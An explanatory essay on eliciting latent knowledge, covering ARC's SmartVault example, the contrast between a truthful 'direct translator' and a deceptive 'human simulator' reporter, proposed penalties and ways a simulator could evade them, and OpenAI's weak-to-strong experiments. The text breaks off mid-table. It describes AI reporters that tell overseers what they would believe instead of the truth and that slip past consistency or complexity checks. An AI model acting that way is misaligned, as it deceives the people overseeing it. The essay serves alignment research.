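# Can average-case experiments tell us whether a superhuman model will report the truth or what humans would believe?

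## Two reporters that fit the same training data

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows, including what its human supervisors cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, named the problem and introduced its standard example. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a security system whose camera can keep showing a diamond in place after it has been stolen, and asked how to train the system to report the theft.

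A modern model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Two networks that compute quite different things but give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, so the examples alone don't determine which one training produces.

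### The SmartVault

ARC's imaginary system, the SmartVault, is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but the useful combinations of actuators are too complicated for the owner to work, so an AI operates them. The core of that AI is the predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video would rate well.

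Good footage usually means the diamond is safe, but an action sequence could also produce good footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief doesn't need to outwit the AI, because if people reward whatever ends in reassuring footage, the AI also earns the reward by helping the thief with the photograph.

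One could install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a sophisticated enough plan may get around any set of sensors. They also think an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is in an unstable position.

Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal after a thief has carried the diamond off. Something in its computation must then reflect the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. ARC doesn't define knowledge formally. Its informal signs of knowledge are that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact in question and that the predictor forecasts better because of it. ARC also keeps to questions with unambiguous answers, such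 as whether the diamond is in the room. It sets aside, for now, questions such as whether an object assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

To get at this knowledge, engineers add a reporter, which is trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. In ARC's design, the reporter is a second "head" on the same network. It uses the same computation as the first head to work out what is going on, then answers a question instead of producing a video.

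People can label the reporter's training examples correctly only when they can tell what happened. So in ARC's simplest proposal, a weaker AI whose plans a human can follow runs the vault to generate the training data. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious to anyone watching. The reporter learns to match people's labels on these easy cases, and ARC hopes it will keep answering truthfully in cases that nobody could have labelled.

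### The direct translator and the human simulator

At least two quite different reporters would match every label.

Christiano and colleagues describe the two reporters by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of linked variables in which evidence about one variable can change the probabilities of others. The two nets may have different variables. The human's may have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's may have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there.

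The direct translator answers from the predictor's model of the room. Asked where the diamond is, it searches the points in space that the predictor represents, finds the diamond, and picks the human phrase that fits its location. The human simulator answers as a human with the same observations would. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer, ignoring everything else the predictor has computed about the room.

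A hypothetical training set has 1,000 cases, each with the question "Is the diamond in the room?" In 900 cases, the diamond is untouched. In 60, a thief takes it in plain view. In 40, someone hangs a photograph in front of the camera lens so crookedly that any viewer would notice. People label all 1,000 cases correctly. Ten later cases come from a more capable vault AI, and in these the diamond is gone and the tampering leaves no trace a human could find.

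| Cases | Right answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with the diamond untouched | Yes | 900 right | 900 right |
| 60 open thefts | No | 60 right | 60 right |
| 40 with obvious tampering | No | 40 right | 40 right |
| **Training total** | | **1,000 right** | **1,000 right** |
| 10 with undetectable tampering | No | 10 right | 0 right |

The 40 cases of obvious tampering do nothing to separate the two reporters, because a viewer who spots the photograph concludes that the camera is no longer reliable, and so does a simulation of that viewer. A larger set of the same sort would do no better. Astral Codex Ten imagines a million correctly labelled cases, and they still fail to distinguish "the diamond is safe" from "humans think the diamond is safe". Both reporters are data-consistent: they give the labelled answer on every training question. (If some labels are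 wrong, matters get worse, since the simulator reproduces the mistakes and the translator does not.)

The ten right answers in the last row assume that the predictor detected the tampering. In cases where it didn't, the direct translator is wrong too. The goal of ELK is a faithful report of the model's latent knowledge, which doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

### Inductive bias

If both reporters fit the labels equally well, inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to produce some solutions that fit the data rather than others. It can come from the network's architecture, from how SGD moves through the possible parameter settings, or from a penalty that engineers add.

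The deliberate kind, a regularizer, is the easiest to write down. Training then minimises

total = loss on the labelled questions + penalty on the reporter.

The penalty might grow with the reporter's complexity or with the computation it uses. Both reporters have the same loss on the 1,000 questions, so training that finds the minimum ends with whichever of the two has the smaller penalty. The research group EleutherAI notes that regularizers sometimes have a Bayesian reading, in which the penalty acts as a prior probability over solutions. On that reading, if the prior odds favour the direct translator by three to one, the odds are still three to one after 1,000 or a million questions that both reporters get right.

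It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which reporter a given bias favours. A penalty on complexity, for example, could favour either one. It could favour the direct translator because the predictor has already found the diamond, whereas the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size however large the predictor grows, while the translation may keep getting longer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that represents the room as low-level physics, where even counting the people in it could take a very complicated translation. Once the translation is more complex than the model of human reasoning, the same penalty would favour the simulator.

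### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experimenters run into an awkward problem when they try to see which kind of solution real training produces. On a question that no human can check, nobody can score the model's answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, got round this by moving the whole arrangement down a level. A small model takes the place of the human, a larger one takes the place of the superhuman system, and the experimenters hold the right answers. For each task they trained three models:

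1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that they trained on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes.
2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that they trained on the supervisor's labels.
3. The ceiling is the same larger model, trained on correct labels. Its accuracy stands in for everything the large model knows about the task.

Weak-to-strong generalization is the name for what happens when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The measure of it is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling that training on weak labels closes:

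PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. Then PGR = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a mathematical analysis of the same setup, writes the ratio in terms of error, as supervisor error minus student error, divided by supervisor error minus ceiling error. In this example that is (40 − 25) / (40 − 20), which is also 0.75.

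The analogy to the two reporters is fairly direct, and Burns and colleagues draw it themselves. A student that copied its supervisor on every question, mistakes included, would correspond to the human simulator and have a PGR of 0. A student that used the weak labels only to work out what the task was, and then answered from its own knowledge, would correspond to the direct translator and have a PGR near 1. One difference is that the weak labels contain errors, so perfect imitation fits the training data better than the truth does, whereas in ARC's clean case the two fit equally well.

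Most students fall somewhere in between, and PGR alone does not show how many of their mistakes repeat the supervisor's. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no test questions and, at the accuracies above, the supervisor gets 400 wrong and the student gets 250 wrong. The student might repeat 250 of the supervisor's mistakes and make no new ones, or it might repeat 150 and make 100 new ones. PGR is 0.75 in both cases, though the first student is much closer to an imitator. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often the student and supervisor agree, and did so separately for the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

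### Averages and worst cases of four kinds

A PGR is an average over test questions, while ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. There are several things one can average over or take the worst case of, so these are not two ends of a single scale. Arguments about ELK quickly go wrong when they confuse those things.

| What varies | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Accuracy over a sample of questions | The one question that draws a false answer |
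| Tasks | Typical PGR over a set of tasks | The task with the lowest PGR |
| Training runs | Mean result over repeated runs | The unluckiest run |
| Ways the predictor might work inside | Success over the designs that training usually produces | Any plausible design on which the method fails |

A reporter's accuracy depends on how its inputs are chosen. Suppose a reporter misses tampering in one out of every 10,000 action sequences, so that its accuracy on randomly drawn sequences is 99.99%. The SmartVault instead searches for sequences that look good, and a search through a million sequences would come across about a hundred on which the reporter is wrong.

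A typical result can hide large differences between tasks. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest students' median performance gap recovered (PGR) across 22 language benchmarks was often above one half, but their PGR was about a tenth when predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. Results can also vary between training runs, because each run starts from random parameter values and uses its examples in a random order. The same recipe could therefore produce a direct translator on one run and a human simulator on the next.

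ELK's "worst case" refers to the last row of the table. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that gets a model to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". This includes not only the variation between repeated runs of today's models, but also larger models and models that learn to represent the world in ways no current model does. For example, ARC does not expect a real predictor to be one tidy Bayes net, but it holds that a predictor could plausibly reason that way about some part of the world, and that a strategy which fails there has failed, however unlikely the case. The case must still be plausible. By the standard in *My research methodology*, a post on this style of research, a strategy seems to work once one cannot think of a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment.

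One can also average over a model's possible parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by one of its researchers, describes an algorithm that reads the parameters of a simple neural network and estimates the network's mean output over random inputs. The bound on the algorithm's error holds on average over random settings of the parameters. A small error on the typical network therefore doesn't establish how large the error is on the particular network that training produced.

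The main weak-to-strong experiments covered 24 tasks with many questions in each, but the models all came from one family, with the same general architecture and the same pretraining data.

People disagree about how much such measurements can establish. Some hold that a method for training reporters is good enough only if we can show by argument that it yields an honest reporter for every plausible way the predictor might work inside. Others hold that real training has regularities, and that experiments on the models we can build will reveal which methods yield honest reporters.

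## The case for requiring a worst-case guarantee

Christiano and colleagues take the stricter position, though they still hope for less than a proof. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before moving to ARC, writes in *My research methodology* that he expects at best some convincing arguments and years of people trying to think of a plausible failure without finding one.

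### The builder and the breaker

ARC does this research as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who tries to describe how each one could fail. The game needs only pen and paper, and one researcher can play both parts. The following example round uses the simplest strategy for the SmartVault.

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that it stays truthful on harder ones.
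2. The breaker proposes a test case, which describes how the predictor works inside and how people arrive at their labels. Here both reason with Bayes nets, but the two nets are different.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, namely the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, namely the human simulator.
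5. The builder can attack the scenario, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction turns up or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the attack succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case, and if it fails, the builder has to find another strategy. Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end with a strategy that holds up on paper and is ready for experiments. It could also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which would make them doubt that ELK is possible.

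A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Suppose the vault's AI swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predictor correctly forecasts reassuring footage because of the swap. Suppose the model can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room". If the reporter then says the diamond is still in the room, the breaker has a valid counterexample and wins.

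The breaker doesn't need to show that training would produce the bad reporter, because ARC treats uncertainty about which reporter SGD would find as reason enough to keep looking. The breaker also doesn't need to show that the test case is likely. A claim about all plausible predictors is false if it fails for one of them, just as a sorting program is incorrect if it puts one list in the wrong order.

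A strategy can also fail by requiring too much computation. ARC compares each one with an "unaligned benchmark", the same system without any attempt to make it honest, and allows the honest version only slightly more computation. This limit reflects a worry about competition. Christiano told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that if a company declines to use valuable but dangerous outputs, its competitors can use them instead.

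### Richer training data

The human simulator can reproduce whatever a viewer would say, so the obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer.

One way to do this is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then supply the labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and plans to exploit number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine, but the operator labels it as compromised. A reporter that simulates the viewer gets this training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

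The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that simulates a more thorough person. People can understand the operator's trick, and a viewer who happened to think of weakness 9 would have caught it. The new reporter therefore reasons with human concepts as well as possible and checks all hundred weaknesses. It goes wrong on the operator's cases only where the trick also fools the predictor, and there the direct translator is wrong too, so the labels no longer separate the two reporters. They diverge later, when the vault AI exploits something entirely outside human understanding, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

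The builder next proposes expanding human understanding. AI assistants could speed up science by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results, and the better-informed people could then operate the vault and label the data. To keep the assistants honest, researchers have proposed training them only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until the pieces are small enough for a person to check. These proposals have difficulties, but ARC assumes that they work because it thinks the strategy fails even then.

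It fails because it may need too much computation. SGD found the predictor's concepts by making whatever changes improved the forecasts, whereas science changes human beliefs in steps that people can follow. Nothing guarantees that the two processes reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. The explanatory model might well take much more computation to train. In that case, a developer whose budget is only slightly above the benchmark's will run out of computation before people have caught up with the predictor. The bad reporter is then one that simulates the best-informed people the budget could produce, and it misses any tampering that depends on something those people never learned.

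Imitative generalization, a more speculative proposal, skips the slow route through science. A computer searches for a change to people's beliefs that would let them predict the data as well as possible, using a learned model of how a person would make predictions after adopting a given change. The search also prefers beliefs that people find plausible, so its goal is roughly

score = log(prior plausibility of the beliefs) + log(probability that the beliefs give to the data).

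If all goes well, the result is a person who understands transistors as well as the predictor does and still knows what a diamond is. But the best-scoring beliefs may leave the diamond out. *My research methodology* describes a predictor that models the world as atoms and can read the camera footage directly off its simulation. In an invented example, beliefs about atoms alone have a log prior of −200 and a log probability for the data of −1,000, for a score of −1,200. Adding a dictionary that identifies which arrangements of atoms are diamonds, robbers and rooms makes the beliefs more complicated, which lowers the log prior to −250. The dictionary doesn't improve the forecasts, because the atoms already account for every pixel, so the score falls to −1,250 and the search chooses the beliefs without the dictionary. A person who adopted those beliefs could forecast the footage but couldn't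 tell whether the diamond was there.

### Ontology mismatch

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world. Ontology mismatch means that the predictor's concepts don't match human ones, and ARC calls the task of working out how the two correspond ontology identification. This task may account for much of the difficulty of ELK, though Christiano and colleagues could not say whether it was half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth.

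They don't expect a mismatch quite like the one between atoms and diamonds, which is an easy example to think about. A predictor might instead work at a higher level than people do. For example, it might forecast social trends from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes, so it would have no ready answer to a question about one person's beliefs. They worry most about messy computations that a person wouldn't recognise as higher-level or lower-level versions of anything familiar, and perhaps not as concepts at all. They point to large language models, where people can make out some of the internal structure but much of it remains obscure.

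People might still be able to find the right translation. Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to aliens handing us the code of a simulation that contains our world, and a program that renders it as video. Ordinary science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code. Finding which parts of it correspond to everyday objects might take only a few years, because we could watch the simulation run and the right match might be obvious once someone found it.

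Even so, that is a hope about what people could recognise, and ARC wants a procedure for recognising the right match in any predictor it might face. ARC also needs a way to train a reporter that uses the match, because a straightforward search for reporters whose answers look right could again turn up a human simulator. After the builder's three attempts to improve the labels, more than one reporter still fits them.

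### Penalties on the reporter

The two reporters compute their answers differently, so the builder can try to penalise the way the human simulator does it.

A penalty on complexity can favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The builder can try to fix this by training a separate reporter for each narrow question, so that the translator needs only a few concepts while the simulator still has to contain the whole human model. This helps only up to a point, because there is no obvious limit on how complicated translating even one concept can become.

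**Computation time** looks better. The simulator has to work through the human model even for one simple question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Looking things up also takes a lot of computation when the predictor has, say, ten trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them. But the simulator may need more computation too, because it tries to infer as much as it can from the footage, and some inferences are extremely hard. Reading an encrypted message without the key is the extreme case. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and the amount of computation this saves might grow as the predictor grows.

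The breaker replies that the training questions may not contain the right sort of problem. If the inferences are easy, the simulator needs only a modest, fixed amount of extra computation. If they are as hard as breaking a code, the predictor probably can't make them either, and direct translation has no advantage. The penalty works only if the dataset includes questions in between, which are hard to work out from the footage but which the predictor has already solved, and if direct translation saves more time than any other shortcut would. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might build such a dataset, and they left this strategy open and found it more hopeful than the ones before it.

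Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor forecasts the video last, so a reporter that needs the finished video before it can answer looks suspect. Training can penalize a reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce what the reporter reads. It also has to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

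Suppose the predictor predicts a night's events in order. At one o'clock a robber puts a false screen in front of the camera, at two he takes the diamond, and at four the screen tears and reveals the empty pedestal. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has reached two o'clock. The human simulator needs the prediction for four o'clock to determine whether a viewer will find out, so the penalty so far favours the translator.

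A more skilled robber might set up a false picture at one o'clock that nobody will ever see through, and take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. At one o'clock it is already certain that no viewer will think the diamond has gone, though he may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond will stay *or* that people will believe it has stayed can then answer "yes", before the translator can answer. If the theft goes ahead, that answer is wrong. If the same shortcut ever saves work on the training questions, where it does no harm, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

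The builder can also exploit the fact that a translator is specific to one predictor. The translator might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, which works only if those variables happen to have the right meanings. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work just as well with a huge number of other predictors. Training could therefore penalize a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors for which it gives sensible-looking answers.

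A human simulator can get round this if it carries a description of its own predictor and produces nonsense whenever someone attaches it to a different one. Some invented scores, in bits, show when that pays:

| Reporter | Complexity | Log₂ of compatible predictors | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Plain human simulator | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Human simulator carrying a 20-bit description | 320 | 0 | 320 |

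If the description took 120 bits instead of 20, the last total would be 420 and the translator would be preferred. So the trick works only if the predictor is simple to describe yet so large that translation is complicated. Christiano and colleagues think a predictor can be both, since a model of low-level physics has a huge number of atoms and only a few laws. But they think a predictor is more typically much more complex than its reporter, and that the penalty is promising in that case.

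The last penalty compares answers across inputs. Two plans might involve almost identical actions and footage, except that a viewer can spot the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering in that case and denies it in the other is probably a human simulator. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to account for the other inputs people might compare, and there are so many possible combinations that answering honestly might take the least work.

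The breaker suggests a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false but consistent set of answers always exists. Otherwise consistency alone would settle the truth, whereas people also rely on assumptions, such as that simple models which worked in the past will keep working. They also suspect that the computation needed to find those answers depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor, finding them would take less computation than translation. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives the translator a large advantage.

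Some of the counterexamples are therefore stronger than others. The ones against richer labels and the complexity penalty are fairly solid if one accepts the predictors they describe. The ones against the penalties on computation time and inconsistency rest on guesses about how much computation certain reporters would need, and nobody has built those reporters or the predictors. By the end of the exercise, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that there was any fundamental obstacle, rather than a collection of technical ones. Still, none of the strategies had passed their test.

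### Reasons for the standard

The argument for requiring a worst-case guarantee is largely about time. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards. Their example is any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, which would work in experiments until the systems became able to do so. A long run of good results therefore wouldn't distinguish it from a method that keeps working. Clear warnings might come only when the danger was very close.

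How much this matters depends on how fast AI moves past that point. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. He reasoned that the cost of running an AI system tends to halve in about a year. He thought the systems of 2021 did too little of the world's work for that to matter much, but once AI systems do the work of researchers, having twice as many of them is a bit like having twice as many researchers. On that schedule, people who discovered their method had failed would have a few years at most to find another.

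It is also reasonable to assume the worst about the reporter's mistakes because of how the reporter is used. The vault's planner searches so many action sequences that it in effect selects for plans whose flaws the reporter leaves out.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to training. SGD searches for a reporter with low loss, not one that deceives people. If only one in a million of the reporters it might produce were a human simulator, most developers would never get one. ARC still wants a worst-case guarantee here because nobody knows how often training on such data yields a human simulator, particularly in models that don't exist yet, and ARC would rather not assume that it's rare.

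Good average performance also can't rule out rare disasters. In his interview with Filan, Christiano gives the example of a system that seems to work well but, once in a quadrillion decisions, starts killing people. He is less worried when any single bad decision does little harm, because developers can keep retraining the system as it makes mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues think people who expect things to go well without a worst-case solution are relying on one of two hopes. One is that ELK will be easy in practice, even for very capable models. The other is that people can get by with weaker AI systems whose work they can still check, and then use those systems to help find something better. ARC would prefer not to depend on either. It adds that theoretical work is useful even if one of these hopes comes true, because experimenters can use a known counterexample to decide what to measure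 and where to expect trouble.

Aiming at the worst case may even make the research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and Christiano and colleagues say they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can test a method on very simple imaginary models, since it has to work for those too, and they don't need to know what future AI will look like.

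### Objections to arguing from failure stories

In *My research methodology*, Christiano responds to the common complaint that the predictors in these stories are nothing like real neural networks, since no network will simulate a room atom by atom. He replies that powerful networks will still do some things that resemble the simple cases, such as making logical deductions, updating on evidence and modelling physics at some level of detail. He doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complicated reasoning. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. He had not seen any method that worked because a model was complex.

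Christiano's reply is good when a method needs every part of the model to behave as intended, but weaker when a method relies on what SGD tends to produce. Such a method might fail on a tidy Bayes net that SGD would never build and still work on every network people train. The reply gives a reason to be suspicious of the method, but doesn't show that it would fail on those networks.

Nobody has defined the word "plausible", either. Rohin Shah, who liked the general method, asked in a comment on the post how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to justify going back to look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

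Some stories fail this test. Christiano keeps adding detail until a story either contradicts something he knows or looks like something that could really happen. The story of a predictor that simulates everything as atoms failed because the predictor's own computer is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. He then changed the story so that the predictor models parts of the world at a high level, but with alien concepts that are simpler than human ones, and the problem of the missing dictionary returned.

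However, a story about a future AI has to leave out nearly everything, so two careful people may disagree about how much detail is enough. A theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on a certain graph, by contrast, can list every point and connection. Christiano accepts that the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded than his own, though he thinks the difference is usually one of degree. He compares his work to the early days of modern cryptography, when people told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, before there were exact definitions of security.

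A commenter on *My research methodology* tried to locate the standard on a scale of five attitudes, each harder to satisfy than the one above it:

1. *Naive alignment*: there is a story about how the method works.
2. *Typical-case alignment*: people have tried hard to think of ways the method could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. *Worst-case alignment*: people have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
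4. *Ordinary paranoia*: people have tried hard and can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. *Security mindset*: on top of that, someone can write out an argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter described Christiano's approach as worst-case alignment, and pointed out that it becomes ordinary paranoia if "plausible" is read generously and typical-case alignment if it is read strictly. Christiano saw no need for a firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure kept getting less plausible over time. He saw the security mindset as a more distant stopping point for the same kind of work, and expected experiments to replace more of the theory as that work progressed.

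That is a sensible attitude for someone deciding what to work on next. It is more awkward as a standard for deciding whether a method is good enough to use, because two people could agree on everything known about the method and still disagree about whether it had passed.

Another commenter raised what may be the hardest objection, which is that accepting a method requires ruling out every plausible story of how it could fail, while rejecting it takes only one. Ruling them all out seems to require knowing how models behave, and this style of research was meant to do without that knowledge.

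The objection has little force while every proposal still has a known counterexample, as every approach to ELK did when ARC published its report, because one failure story is enough to reject a proposal. The objection would matter once a proposal survived. Christiano says that researchers could then try to argue that no failure story can exist. If they couldn't find such an argument, they would know only that capable people had looked for a failure for years without finding one. That would be evidence, but its strength would depend on how widely those people had searched, so it would be more like a good record in experiments than a proof.

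Christiano doesn't propose to rely on such a record alone. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what else he would do before letting a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano replied that he would want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, and tests on inputs that people had chosen to cause trouble. He would also want training runs under conditions as unfavourable as the safety argument allows, and measurements of how the results change with scale. He thinks theory and experiment should proceed together from the start, partly because the theory may fail.

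## The case for learning from average-case experiments

ARC's breaker can win a round by describing a human simulator that training might produce. Other researchers would rather find out which reporter training does produce. They expect this to depend on facts about neural networks that are hard to work out on paper, such as which concepts a network forms and which it uses most readily when it learns a new task.

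Collin Burns, the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, suspects that such incidental facts about deep learning will be very helpful for ELK and possibly indispensable. He worries that much theoretical work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is ungrounded or intractable, and that many experiments test methods that would stop working once models know more than people do. He wants experiments on current models that give good reason to expect the same result from much more capable ones.

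### What the labels have to teach

Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Finetuning is the shorter training that follows, on examples of a particular task. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model has already learned most of what it needs by the time finetuning starts. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. Its supervisor doesn't have to teach it about code, and can just use labeled examples to show which of the many things it has learned about a program people are asking for.

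Labels can do this even if many of them are wrong. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 film reviews according to whether the reviewer liked the film, and gets 700 right. Most of its mistakes are on sarcastic reviews, because it relies heavily on words of praise. These invented figures show how well the labels fit four things a student could learn to report:

| What the student reports | Labels matched, out of 1,000 |
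|---|---|
| Whether the review is long | about 500 |
| Whether the reviewer liked the film | 700 |
| Whether the review contains words of praise | 900 |
| What the supervisor would answer | 1,000 |

Even though 300 of the labels are wrong, they easily rule out the review's length. But they fit the last two rows better than the truth, and a student trained for long enough would learn to do what the last row describes. So the elicitation argument also needs a claim about inductive bias. It must be easier for a pretrained model to learn to report whether the reviewer liked the film than to reproduce the supervisor's confusion about sarcasm, and training must stop while that difference still affects what the student learns.

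Christiano and colleagues at ARC call it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained only on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly. The predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human language. ARC won't rely on this, but experimenters can measure how often it holds.

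### Concepts that models share with people

Labels can't pick out a concept the model doesn't have. If the predictor has no concept of a diamond, the reporter has to construct one, and the elicitation argument is much weaker.

In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a reason for optimism about this, the natural abstractions hypothesis. As Burns and colleagues summarise it, neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to elicit. The idea is that some ways of dividing up the world are useful to almost anything that has to predict it. A diamond keeps its shape and moves as one piece, so a predictor can forecast the footage with much less work by tracking one diamond than by tracking every atom. SGD would then produce a model with the concept of a diamond for much the same reason people developed it, and the reporter would need to do little translation.

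There is some evidence that networks converge on similar concepts. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. But networks could agree because they all learned from material that people made, and that wouldn't show that a network far beyond human knowledge would keep human concepts. The hypothesis that networks converge is also only about a tendency, so it doesn't answer ARC's breaker.

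### How many features behave like the truth

Burns has another argument, specifically about truth. It grew out of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a simple classifier could often tell true statements from false ones from a language model's internal activity, without any labels.

Burns thinks keeping track of whether a text is true helps a model predict what comes next, because a document that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. Networks also often represent useful features in a simple way. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers have found that a feature such as the sentiment of a passage can correspond to a single direction in the space of those numbers. Finally, truth has logical properties that few other features of a sentence share. For example, if a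 statement is true, its negation is false.

Burns therefore expects a very capable language model to have only a handful of features that behave like truth. One would represent what the model itself takes to be true, and another what people would say. There might also be one for what a misaligned AI would say. But it would rarely be useful for the model to compute, for every question, what Bill Gates in particular would think. If there are eight candidates, researchers need only three more bits of information to pick out the right one, since 2³ = 8. Burns thinks that even if 1,024 candidates remained, which would require ten bits, most of the problem would be solved.

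He suggests getting one of those bits from questions that people can't answer. The feature for what people would say should be around 50% on these questions, while the feature for what the model believes should be close to 0% or 100%.

This works when people realize they don't know the answer. It would not work for the SmartVault, because someone watching footage of a diamond on its pedestal doesn't feel unsure. If the footage is fake, the two features give confident but opposite answers, and researchers would need some other way to tell which feature is which.

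A superhuman model also might not have such a simple feature for truth. Burns put the chance at about 75–80% that it would have one, or would after a modest change in how people prompt or train it, and most of that figure came from the second possibility. Present models learn about truth from text in which people discuss things they understand. It is less clear why a model would have a simple way to represent whether an English sentence is true when the sentence is about something no human understands.

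### The two hopes

All of this supports the first of the two hopes that Christiano and colleagues attribute to optimists, that ELK will be easy in practice. Finetuning on questions that people can answer confidently might be enough. If it isn't, another method might work, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations the parts of a network perform. On this view, nobody will ever encounter a predictor that models the world in atoms and has no concept of a diamond.

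The other hope, which doesn't require ELK to be easy, is that people can get by with weaker AI systems whose work they can still check. AI systems could help with the checking by debating each other in front of a human judge, and interpretability might reduce the risk that one of them is deceiving people. The systems might then solve alignment before anyone builds an AI for which ELK is a serious problem.

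Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who would be content to leave ELK unsolved if it is a real problem. But Christiano gave only about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. If it isn't, developers who build superhuman systems anyway will have to rely on one of these hopes.

### OpenAI's experiments

GPT-4 was the largest model in Burns and colleagues' 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. Pretraining it took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

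They used three kinds of task:

- **Language datasets.** They took 22 existing datasets, on subjects including ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, and turned each into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model had to give the best first move in a position.
- **Chat preferences.** The model saw two or more replies to a user and had to predict which one people preferred. Developers train a model to do this, called a reward model, and then use its scores to train chatbots.

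Students trained on their supervisors' labels, with nothing added, nearly always did better than their supervisors. How much better depended greatly on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | Change that helped | PGR with the change |
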